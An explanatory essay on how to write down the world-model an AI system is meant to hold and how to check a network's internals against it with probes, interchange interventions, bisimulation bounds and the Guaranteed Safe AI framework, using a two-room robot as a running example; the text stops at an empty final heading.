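# Specifying the world-model an AI system should hold, and checking its internals against it

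## What a world-model is and what checking one involves

A world-model is an internal representation of an environment that a system uses to predict that environment or act in it. Examples include a navigation program's map of the streets and a chess program's record of where each piece stands. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds and trying out actions there first.

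The designer of an AI system may want it to represent its environment in a particular way, and may also want evidence that it does. For example, the designer of a household robot might specify that the robot should keep track of the walls, the furniture and its own position, and might want to confirm that it does before it enters anyone's house. The intended model is a description like this, fixed before anyone checks the system.

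Good performance is weak evidence that a system holds the intended model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network (a program whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer) that researchers trained to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training data, but the researchers then noticed that it tended to answer "malignant" when a ruler appeared in the picture, because the lesions photographed with rulers in their data were more often malignant. Another network played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels. Neither problem showed in the original test scores, which is why some researchers want to examine what a system represents internally as well as what it does.

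### State and dynamics

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world-model. The Shanghai team finds no consensus on what one is, what it should predict or how to build it, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the evidence on whether networks learn them as mixed. There is more agreement about the parts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, reduce the various usages to observation, state and dynamics. An observation is raw data from the environment, such as a video frame. The state is a set of variables that sums up the environment at one moment and leaves out whatever does not matter for the task. The dynamics are the rules by which one state leads to the next, often under the influence of an action:

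S_{t+1} = T(S_t, A_t)

Here S_t is the state at time t, A_t is the action, and T is the transition function.

A system with both parts must estimate the current state from its observations and predict what the state will become. Estimation can be hard. A single frame of a rolling ball shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so the system must combine several frames. Once the ball has rolled behind a sofa, the current frame shows neither its position nor its velocity. When the observations don't determine the state, the best a system can do is assign probabilities to the possible states. The probability distribution an ideal observer would assign is called a belief state.

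Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can help someone answer. At the bottom is a look-up table, which holds memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. A map of the solar system comes next. It shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but not how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. That requires a simulator that computes the gravitational forces. In the terms above, the map has state without dynamics, the orrery has dynamics for one fixed arrangement, and the simulator has dynamics that still apply when someone changes the conditions.

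These two parts need separate evidence. The Shanghai team points out that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable as a simulator if it loses track of hidden state or of cause and effect. A model may also infer a compact, useful state but render it badly. Wang and colleagues explain that many video generators use the whole history of past frames instead of keeping a compact state. To compare such a system with a written specification, an investigator has to recover whatever the network represents from its intermediate calculations, because there is no separate list of variables to inspect.

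### A definition that experimenters can test

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition meant for this situation. The definition covers only state, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to future work. Its example is a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner.

The world, W, is the real living room with everything in it. The observation function, α, represents the whole process that turns the room into a camera image, and these images make up the input space, X. The network as a whole is a function, f, from images to motor commands, Y. Cutting the network at an intermediate stage splits f into two parts. The first part, f₁, turns an image into activations, Z, which are the numbers that the network's units produce at that stage. The second part, f₂, turns the activations into motor commands. The cut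 has to catch everything that flows from input to output, since otherwise information about the room could reach the motor commands without passing through Z.

In this example, the world-model M is the robot's simplified state on a floor plan of the room, such as two coordinates and a heading. There are two routes from the room to M. The modelling function, φ₁, goes directly, roughly as a surveyor with a tape measure would. The other route goes through the camera and the network to a readout, g, which maps the network's activations to a point on the floor plan.

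W → (φ₁) → M

W → (α) → X → (f₁) → Z → (g) → M

The network contains the world-model M if the two routes agree:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circle means applying the function on its right first. Suppose the surveyor finds the robot two metres from the left wall and three metres from the door. Running the camera image from that moment through the first part of the network and then applying g should also give two and three, and the results should match the surveyor's measurements for the robot's other possible positions too. Real networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They add that an approximate match is evidence for a world-model that explains only part of the system's behaviour, perhaps alongside rules of thumb.

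An experimenter needs only many pairs of activations and measured positions, and doesn't have to write down W or α in full, which would be infeasible for a real living room. Under the definition, a system can behave perfectly without having a world-model. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards flawlessly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, which on their account has no model of the game.

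### Why the functions must be simple

Without further limits, the equation would hold for every network, because one could pick any g, define φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, and let M be the set of its outputs. Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions that the experimenter chooses in advance.

The limit on φ₁ keeps M meaningful, in that a person should be able to describe M in terms of the world, as they can a position on a floor plan but not an arbitrary scramble of facts about the room. When the world has a precise mathematical form, as in arithmetic problems, ordinary notions of a simple function are enough to set this limit. In other cases, Li and colleagues fall back on functions that people can interpret, which in practice often means human labels. They concede that this class is somewhat vague.

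The limit on g guards against a different mistake. If g were a large and powerful network, it could compute the robot's position itself from activations that merely preserve the camera image. Its success would then show little about f₁ except that f₁ had not destroyed the position information in the image. Usually g is linear, so each coordinate in M is a weighted sum of the activations. A stricter choice is to let g read only one unit.

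A well-known case from 2017 fits the stricter choice. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. In the notation of Li and colleagues, M is the writer's sentiment, φ₁ is a human labeller's judgement, and g reads the sentiment from that one unit.

### The "learned" condition and its companions

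Even a simple readout can succeed just because the answer is easy to compute from the input. Suppose the camera image gets steadily brighter as the robot nears the window. A weighted sum of the pixel values would then give the distance to the window, so we would learn nothing about what the network had computed by finding that distance in its activations. Li and colleagues call a world-model *learned* only if no comparably simple function of the input gives the same output as the readout. In symbols, there must be no simple h from X to M with h = g ∘ f₁.

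This condition excludes more than one might expect, because counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear representation of many facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the activations of language models (networks trained to predict text) hold linear representations of places and dates, but Li and colleagues argue that more work is needed to show that the networks learned these.

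Their second example comes from mathematics. An observer records one number at each step from a system whose state has n variables. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings (seven for three variables) are enough to reconstruct the full state up to a smooth distortion. A network trained on such readings might therefore have intermediate layers that mirror the entire system. This is less remarkable than it looks, because the recent readings already contained that information.

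Comparing simple functions on X with simple functions on Z can be unfair if the two spaces differ greatly in size, because a linear function on the larger space has more weights to adjust. Li and colleagues suggest a control from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which replaces f₁ with a random function and fits a new readout to its output. If the new readout cannot recover M, the original readout's success probably depends on what the network learned in training.

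A world-model is *emergent*, in their vocabulary, if it also can't be read directly from the output. A vacuum cleaner's network that has to report the machine's coordinates will almost inevitably represent them somewhere inside. This case doesn't interest a scientist who wants to know what networks learn without being taught, but a designer has no reason to mind and may well have set the task to produce that representation.

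The last condition is that the world-model must affect the network's output. A perfect floor plan might sit in one part of the activations while the rest of the network uses only the other part. The equation φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α would hold, but the floor plan would have no effect on where the robot went. A world-model is *causally complete* if its value fully determines the network's output. Li and colleagues think that this may be achievable for small artificial tasks such as modular addition (clock arithmetic) but doubt that anyone will find a causally complete world-model in ChatGPT. They call a model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. The sentiment unit meets this weaker condition, although it generally does not determine the next character by itself. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at zero while the network wrote, human labellers judged the text negative, and when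 they held it at one, the text came out positive.

### Tools for looking inside a network

In practice, the readout g is a linear probe. The experimenter might collect several thousand camera images with measured robot positions, run the images through the network, and record the activations. Ordinary regression then finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts position. High accuracy on new images shows that position can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

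To fit a probe, one has to know in advance which variable to look for. A sparse autoencoder does without labels. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, and so on in the space of activations, and learns to rebuild each activation vector z from a few of them:

z ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_k d_k

Here b is a fixed offset. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and, typically, the total size of the coefficients c, so most of them are zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that give a particular direction a large coefficient and try to name what those inputs share, such as the robot being near a doorway. People attach these names afterwards, so comparing the list with an intended model takes a further step.

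An interchange intervention tests whether activations play the causal role that the intended model assigns them. The experimenter runs the network on one image, in which the robot stands by the left wall, and on another, in which it stands by the door. The experimenter then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations that supposedly encode position with those from the second. If the intended model is right about these activations, the motor commands should now suit a robot standing by the door in a scene otherwise identical to the first. The experimenter repeats this over many pairs of images and counts how often the output matches the prediction. If the intended model correctly predicts the effects of such swaps in general, it is a causal abstraction of the network, a relation for which researchers have worked out formal criteria.

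### Three questions about one model

Engineers who build simulations have long distinguished verification from validation. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". The US Department of Defense (2024) makes the same distinction and requires accreditation for a specific intended use. NASA also uses the term "conceptual validation" for checking a design against the world before looking at any working implementation.

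Applied to a neural network, validation asks whether the intended model fits the world, and verification asks whether the network matches the intended model. The second of these divides again, because a network may contain a model without using it. That leaves three questions, and the vacuum cleaner can go wrong at each of them. A network that does not contain the floor plan cannot use it either, but a network may contain the plan without using it, or contain and use a plan that does not fit the home:

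| Question | How the vacuum cleaner might fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intended model fit the world? | The floor plan leaves out the stairs. The network represents the plan faithfully, steers by it, and the robot falls. | Comparison of the floor plan with real homes |
| Does the system contain the intended model? | The floor plan is right, but the network registers only how close the nearest obstacle is. | Probes, with controls for what the input already gives away |
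| Does the system use the intended model? | The network represents the floor plan, but its motor commands depend on something else. | Interchange interventions and other edits to activations |

No amount of work on the network's internals would reveal the missing stairs. A model is also validated only for a range of conditions. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the region of inputs where a model's responses compare well with the data or knowledge used to judge it. A floor plan that worked well in single-storey flats has not been validated for a house with a cellar.

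In practice, answering either question helps answer the other, because people can notice that a system's picture of the world is wrong only if they can see it. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes the touchscreen of a Tesla, which shows the driver what the car has inferred about the state of the road. At a stop light, the surrounding cars sometimes flicker on the screen and jump between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg consider this useful because it reminds the driver that the car models its surroundings imperfectly.

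### Three approaches

One way to give a system a world-model is to write the intended model explicitly, as equations, tables or code that people can read. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, notes that this is standard in classical software, where a video game may keep detailed maps, the location of each character and the contents of the player's inventory. Another is to train a network on data without prescribing its world-model and then read out what it has learned. Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that networks contain interpretable models of their world even when nobody built them in. A third is to train a network with added objectives or constraints that push its internals to match a model people have already written.

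The approaches require different amounts of checking. Anyone can open an explicit model's file and see what it contains, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether the model fits the world and whether the rest of the system acts on it. With a freely trained network, it takes experiments to find out whether the network contains the specified model and whether it uses it. Training to a specification is an attempt to ensure in advance that the network contains the model, but a low training error on the added objective does not by itself establish that the matching activations guide what the network does.

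## How an intended world-model is written down

Under any of the three approaches, designers can check a system only against a model that someone has written down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines a specification as a definition of desired system behaviour. An intended world-model is a different sort of specification because it describes what a system should represent, and two systems that behave alike may represent different things. Designers can write the model in several notations, each of which settles some questions about it and leaves others to whoever builds or checks the system.

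Most of them can express this small example. A robot is in one of two rooms, A or B. When it tries to move to the other room, it gets there with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. A sensor reports the right room with probability 0.8. At the start, both rooms are equally likely.

### Lists of concepts and transition systems

The simplest specification is a list of labelled concepts. For the robot, it could have a single entry, "room", with the values A and B and a rule for deciding which applies (say, the room that contains the robot's centre). This gives the designer a vocabulary and a way to label examples, which is enough to fit a probe. The list doesn't specify how the value changes or how much weight to give a sensor reading. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating agents built on language models, suggests richer notations for different parts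 of an agent's world-model, including knowledge graphs, which add named relations between concepts, and planning languages, in which each action has preconditions and effects.

A transition system adds the dynamics. The designer lists the states, the actions, and the states each action can lead to. If the outcomes are uncertain, each gets a probability, and the usual form is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) writes as a tuple (S, A, R, T, γ). S and A are the states and actions, T gives the transition probabilities, R gives a numerical reward for each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the robot's wheels slip more often as the battery runs down, the designer therefore has to include the battery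 level in the state along with the room.

An MDP also assumes that the agent can see the state. A partially observed MDP drops this assumption and adds the probability of each observation in each state. The robot can then have only a belief about its room. Writing b for the probability that it is in A, a reading of "A" changes b to

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

and a move changes it to

0.1b + 0.9(1 − b)

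| Event | Calculation | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 |
| Sensor reads A | 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) | 0.8 |
| Robot tries to move | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Sensor reads B | 0.2 × 0.26 / (0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.74) | about 0.08 |

The move makes the robot's position slightly less certain, since the move may have failed. The last reading matches the move's likely result, so the probability of B rises to about 92%.

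These rules determine a numerical belief for every possible history, so a designer can require a network to represent both the room and that belief. Researchers have found such belief states in transformers, the networks behind most language models. The notation does not specify how a network should store the belief.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model keeps the hidden states and the probabilities but needs no reward. Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, write the version with actions as a collection of matrices, one for each pair of an action and an observation. Each entry is the probability that the system goes from one state to another and produces that observation. For a move followed by the reading "B", the matrix is:

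| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| To B | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

Multiplying it by the belief (0.8, 0.2) gives (0.052, 0.592). Dividing by the sum, 0.644, gives about 0.08 for room A, so one multiplication replaces the last two rows of the earlier table.

Lumbreras and colleagues count a model as faithful if it gives every observation the right probability after every history. This standard determines the observable statistics but not the hidden states. A designer could split room A into two states that behave identically, and the predictions would not change. A network could therefore match all of a hidden Markov model's predictions without having anything that corresponds to "room A". A designer who cares about the rooms has to add labels.

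A designer who chooses a finite number of states is also making an assumption about the world. Lumbreras and colleagues construct worlds in which every finite classical model, however many states it has, misestimates future reward by more than a fixed average amount along some possible course of events. A model whose memory is a single qutrit (a quantum system with three levels) reproduces these worlds exactly. The result doesn't suggest that a household robot would run into this problem, because the worlds are mathematical constructions and the errors are averaged over unending sequences. But it does show that adding states to a finite classical model won't always bring it as close to the world as one likes.

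### Causal models and programs

A structural causal model describes what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. As Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it, it consists of variables, the possible values of each, and an equation that sets each variable from its "parents", the variables that directly affect it. For one attempted move, the robot's equations could be:

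New room = old room if Slip is yes, otherwise the other room

Reading = new room if Fault is no, otherwise the other room

Slip is "yes" with probability 0.1 and Fault with probability 0.2, so the probabilities are the same as before. An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value. Suppose an engineer forces the sensor to read "B" after the move. The reading no longer depends on the room, so the probability of A should stay at 0.26 instead of falling to 0.08.

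The equations also determine what would have happened in other circumstances, which the transition probabilities alone do not. Suppose the robot was in A, tried to leave and stayed. With a single Slip variable, it would also have stayed if it had started in B. If the designer had given each room its own slip variable, the chance of that would be only 0.1. The two versions have identical transition tables, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the wheels or the doorsteps cause the slips.

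A program can express the same model in three lines:

- start: room is A or B with equal probability
- move: with probability 0.9, change room
- sense: with probability 0.8 return room, otherwise return the other room

A program has to be precise enough to run, and it can cover many cases with one rule. With ten rooms, the transition table for a single action would have a hundred entries, while the program might barely grow. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes the choice as "programs instead of weights" (a network's learned settings). It surveys existing strategies and finds a tension between fidelity and scale on one side and verifiability, steerability and data efficiency on the other. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is supporting work on a language for writing world-models.

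*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be represented as a causal model. The same interventions therefore make sense for programs. However, programs contain many counters and temporary values that correspond to nothing in the world, so a designer who wants a network to mirror a program still has to specify which of the program's variables the network must match.

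### Sets of models

All of this assumes that the designer knows the robot changes rooms with probability 0.9. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want world-models that can support quantitative safety guarantees. They distinguish Bayesian uncertainty, where the designer can assign probabilities to the possibilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where the designer has no good basis for doing so. Under Knightian uncertainty, the specification can be a set of models, and any guarantee has to hold for every model in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour in particular. A model could include a range of things a person might do without specifying how likely each one is.

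Suppose the designer knows only that a move succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 1. If the probability that the robot is in room A starts at 0.8, it is between 0.20 and 0.32 after the move and between about 0.06 and 0.11 after the reading "B". Suppose the robot is allowed to lock room A by remote control only if the probability that it is inside is below 0.1. It could lock the room under the single model, which gives 0.08, but not under the set, because one model in the set gives 0.105. Widening the set therefore allows fewer actions, although a wider set is easier to defend.

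### Matching the state and the transitions

A written model is of little use for checking until the designer has also said what counts as a match. The weakest of three standards is the readout condition of Li and colleagues, under which a simple function of the activations must return the intended state. The robot's network has no direct access to the room, so the fair target is the belief. If zₜ stands for the activations at time t and bₜ for the belief that the written model gives at that time, the condition is

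g(zₜ) = bₜ for every history

A stronger standard requires the transitions to agree. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, formulate it for networks with two parts. An encoder turns the observations so far into activations, and a predictor calculates the next activations from the current ones and an action. Let f be the true dynamics, f̂ the predictor, and r the route from the true state through the observations and the encoder to the activations. Then for every state s and action a,

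f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Encoding the state and then predicting the effect of an action must give the same result as taking the action and then encoding the new state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also require the encoding r to give different activations for different states. Without that requirement, a network whose activations were always zero would pass.

The robot can meet the readout condition and fail this one. Suppose its encoder computes the belief perfectly, so that a probe reads 0.8, 0.26 and 0.08 at the right moments and gets a perfect score, but the predictor, which the robot uses to plan ahead, has learned that moves succeed with probability 0.6. Starting from 0.8, the predictor forecasts 0.44 after one move instead of 0.26. After two moves it forecasts 0.51 instead of 0.69, so a two-move plan relies on a forecast close to a coin toss.

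Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately produced the same failure in a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They left the encoded state untouched and added noise to the transitions. The probes kept a perfect score while the controller's reward fell. They then tested trained systems by running each predictor on its own output for several steps and measuring how well its forecast matched the encoder's activations on the real observations. A perfect predictor would score 100%. After ten steps on the cart and pole, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% when given the true state but only 29.6% when it learned from camera images. Across the tasks, positions were mostly easy to decode from the activations, and controllers with very low forecast scores could still earn high rewards.

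These were three simple, deterministic tasks, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples, not as a verdict on all such systems. The score also covers the whole set of activations, so a network could lose points on features that a designer's specification never mentions. To check a network against a written model with dynamics T, it would be more direct to apply the readout to the forecast:

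g(f̂(z, a)) = T(g(z), a)

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did something close to this for the cart and pole. They decoded the forecasts into physical quantities and found that all three families of system diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps when given camera input.

### Coarser models and error bounds

Most specifications are coarser than the world, so several real states have to correspond to one state in the model. A homomorphism is a map φ from detailed states to coarse ones that preserves the dynamics. The coarse model's probability of entering a group of states must equal the total probability of landing anywhere in that group:

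T̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a) = sum of T(s″ | s, a) over all s″ with φ(s″) = φ(s′)

The rewards must agree as well. The full definition for MDPs also lets actions have different names in the two models.

Bisimulation expresses a similar idea as a relation between states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the concept to work by Robin Milner and David Park around 1980 on concurrent computer processes. For example, if a move succeeds with probability 0.9 from both the near half and the far half of room A, and the halves are otherwise alike, the designer can safely merge them.

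If the probabilities were 0.88 and 0.92, exact bisimulation would forbid the merger. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) describes this as instability, since slight numerical differences can produce a completely different grouping. The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance d between states. One such distance guarantees, as *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recalls, that

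|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

where V\* is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can obtain from a state. States that are close together are therefore worth nearly the same.

Another remedy is to allow a fixed amount of error. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between merged states, and ε_T the largest difference in their transition probabilities, added up over the groups. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the coarse model's estimate of an action's long-run value is off by at most

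(1 / (1 − γ)) × (ε_R + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)))

*Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (2020) defines these error terms but prints only the second bracket as the bound. That bracket limits the error from a single step of lookahead. The factor in front is necessary because errors can recur at every step. For example, if two merged states each last forever and give rewards that differ by ε_R, their true values differ by ε_R / (1 − γ), and no single estimate can be right for both.

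For the two halves of room A, ε_T is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With equal rewards, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 3.6, where the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.08, and the highest possible value is 2. A small mismatch in the transitions therefore does little harm over a short horizon, but over a long one the bound is too loose to be much use, even if the actual error is small.

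Bisimulation distances are also hard to compute for large systems. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) avoids computing them by proving that the distance between states and their encoded versions is small on average whenever certain local losses are small. Because this guarantee covers only the average, rare states could still be badly wrong. A model that fails these criteria can still be useful. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) studies agents that plan at a coarse level and act at a fine one, and proves that some coarse models meet its conditions for being carried out in the detailed world even though no homomorphism connects the two.

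### Matching under intervention

The third standard concerns cause and effect inside the system, and the test for it is the interchange intervention. Call the input of the altered run the base, b, and the input that supplies the replacement values the source, s. Let Z be the swapped activations and V the matching variable in the intended model. For Geiger and colleagues, the intended model is a causal abstraction of the network, with respect to V, if for all pairs of inputs

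output of the model on b with V set to V(s) = output of the network on b with Z set to Z(s)

after translating the network's output into the model's terms. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of pairs for which this holds.

Suppose the robot has to report its most likely room after a move. In the base run the sensor first read "A", so the robot's probability of being in A before the move is 0.8. In the source run the sensor read "B", so that probability is 0.2. Copying the belief activations from the source run into the base run should raise the probability of A after the move from 0.26 to 0.74 and change the report from B to A. If the report stays the same, the network is using something other than those activations to produce it.

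A tiny network from the same paper behaves correctly but doesn't match its intended model. It computes "and", outputting "true" only when both inputs are true, and gets all four cases right. In the intended model, two internal variables each carry one input. But each of the network's two internal units also receives a little of the other input, and their sum has to exceed 1 for the output to be "true". Suppose we swap in the first unit's value from the input (true, false), which is 0.45, and the second unit's value from (false, true), which is 0.5. The intended model gives "true", but the network gives "false" because the sum is only 0.95. The network's output differs from the intended model's in six of the 32 possible swaps, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

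That figure sounds better than it is. The right answer after a swap is "false" in 24 of the 32 cases, so a network that always output "false" would score 75%. Of the eight swaps that should produce "true", this network gets two right. An interchange score needs a baseline, just as a probe does. (Geiger and colleagues also use such swaps to train networks, and a single training step brings this one to 100%.)

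Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a more general definition. Let τ translate the values of the network's variables into values of the model's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the model. For every intervention I that has a translation,

τ(result of the network under I) = result of the model under ω(I)

For approximate matches, the designer must choose how to measure disagreement, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the results. An average suits a researcher who wants to know how much of a network's behaviour a model explains. A definition from Sander Beckers and colleagues uses the largest disagreement instead, which is more appropriate if a single failure could hurt somebody.

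An interchange test covers only the variables and outputs that the designer includes. If the robot only reports its current room, swaps will not reveal errors in the predictor it uses for planning. To test the dynamics too, the designer can write a causal model with a separate variable for the room after each move.

The specification also has to limit how activations may correspond to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any network to any algorithm. The same difficulty led Li and colleagues to insist on a simple readout. Many researchers allow only linear maps, but that assumes networks encode information linearly. If that assumption is dropped, the paper finds no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate one.

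### How much to specify

Designers have to decide how detailed the model should be. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a kind of alignment between a detailed causal model and a coarser one, and show that every such alignment can be built from three operations: dropping a variable, combining several variables into one, and merging some of a variable's values. The robot's designer might drop the colour of the walls, combine the speeds of two wheels into "move", and merge thousands of positions into A and B.

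The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a bird that pecks at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A specification can also be too specific. If it requires the robot to represent its position to the millimetre, a network that tracks the rooms perfectly will fail because it lacks detail that its task never needed. But the designer has merged too many positions if moves succeed far more often from the doorway than from the far corner, because "in A" then has no single success probability.

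One compromise is to give ranges of transition probabilities instead of single numbers. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) does this when merging states to shrink large probabilistic models. The resulting models have a smaller one-step error than ordinary ones of similar size. The range 0.88 to 0.92 covers both halves of room A, whereas any single number is wrong for at least one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise discuss "sound" abstractions, which allow everything the world can do and possibly more. If something provably cannot happen in such a model, it cannot happen in the world either.

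A specification can also be partial. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world-model doesn't have to make predictions about everything, and that its predictions can be imprecise. If the designer requires the robot to represent its room, it may still represent the battery as well. To rule out representing something, such as who is at home, the designer has to add a separate requirement. A specification can also cover only some situations. Li and colleagues define a local world-model as one that holds only for some states of the world, and they speculate that this may be the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. The designer should state where a local specification applies, since a failed probe outside that region isn't evidence that the system violates it.

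### Concepts that only people can label

Unlike "in room A", many of the concepts that matter most for safety have no definition that someone could check by measurement. Li and colleagues mention "is grammatical" and "is socially toxic" as terms that people understand but struggle to formalise. Human labels then have to serve as the definition.

A set of labels defines a concept only on the labelled examples. Many functions fit the same ten thousand labelled sentences but differ on the next one, so two networks could match every label and still have different concepts. People also disagree about borderline cases. If two labellers agree about 85 sentences in 100, and a probe matches one of them equally often, we can't tell from that number whether the network has got the concept wrong or the concept has no sharp boundary. The specification therefore has to include who labels the examples,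 what instructions they are given, and what happens when they disagree.

Harm is even harder to specify, and Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate. They point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world. A labeller who sees only the advice doesn't have those facts. Interventions are also difficult to define for concepts like harm and toxicity. It is clear what it would mean to put the robot in room B and leave everything else alone, but much less clear what it would mean to make a sentence toxic without changing anything else about it.

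Dalrymple and colleagues describe a compromise in which the top level of a safety specification is written in logic, while neural networks link some of its terms to the physical world. A rule such as "never enter a room where someone is distressed" could then be written exactly in logic, with a trained classifier used to determine who counts as distressed. Someone would still have to check whether the classifier had learned the right concept.

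## The case for writing the model explicitly

The argument for writing the model explicitly is that designers can read it directly, whereas they have to infer a trained network's model from probes and interventions. If a household robot's floor plan omits the stairs, someone who reads the plan can see this before the robot moves and add them by editing a line.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to aim for a readable world-model rather than a readable policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions), which is that a policy may be much more complicated than the world it operates in. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than any policy that plays chess well, so a person could check a written model of the game without understanding how a strong program picks its moves. They leave open whether the model or the policy would be easier to make readable in a given field.

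They also argue that testing alone can't give strong assurance. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a good test record rests on assumptions about the world. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. But people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An explicit model has to include some assumption about other drivers, which a regulator can then read and dispute.

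### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of proposals with three components "Guaranteed Safe AI". The world-model gives transition probabilities, or a set of alternatives if the designers can't settle on one version. The safety specification assigns each combination of a policy and a world-model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone gets hurt. The verifier calculates that number or proves a bound on it. A system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set that range through collective deliberation.

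Without a world-model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that a robot's motors never exceed a certain speed, but not that the robot never knocks anyone over, because that depends on what happens in the world after the system issues a command.

The AI system under test can be an opaque network that doesn't have to contain the world-model, as long as its actions pass the verifier. Designers then don't have to find the intended model among the network's activations, but they need to know that the written model fits the world and that the network can't take actions that haven't passed the verifier.

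To see what a guarantee covers, suppose the robot is x steps from a staircase and always tries to move away from it. In the written model, each move succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the wheels slip and the robot ends up one step closer. The specification requires the probability of ever reaching the stairs to be below 0.1%. No test can run forever, but a verifier can use this function:

V(x) = 0.25^x

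V equals 1 at the stairs. Its expected value after one move is

0.8 × 0.25^(x+1) + 0.2 × 0.25^(x−1) = 0.25^x

so on average it stays the same. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. From five steps away, that is 0.25^5, or just under 0.1%, so the robot passes. Mathematicians call a function like V a certificate. Finding one can be difficult, but checking this one takes a line of algebra.

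The proof applies only to the written model. If the floor is wet and the wheels slip 40% of the time, the real probability of falling from the same spot is about 13%, even though the proof is correct. The designers can allow for this by using a set of models. If the set includes every slip probability up to 30%, the lowest upper bound they can prove on the probability of falling from five steps away is 1.4%, and the robot has to start at least nine steps from the stairs to pass.

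Dalrymple and colleagues give a rough rule for a model that may be wrong in ways nobody has listed. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proven to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% over a thousand steps.

### Specifications and verifiers

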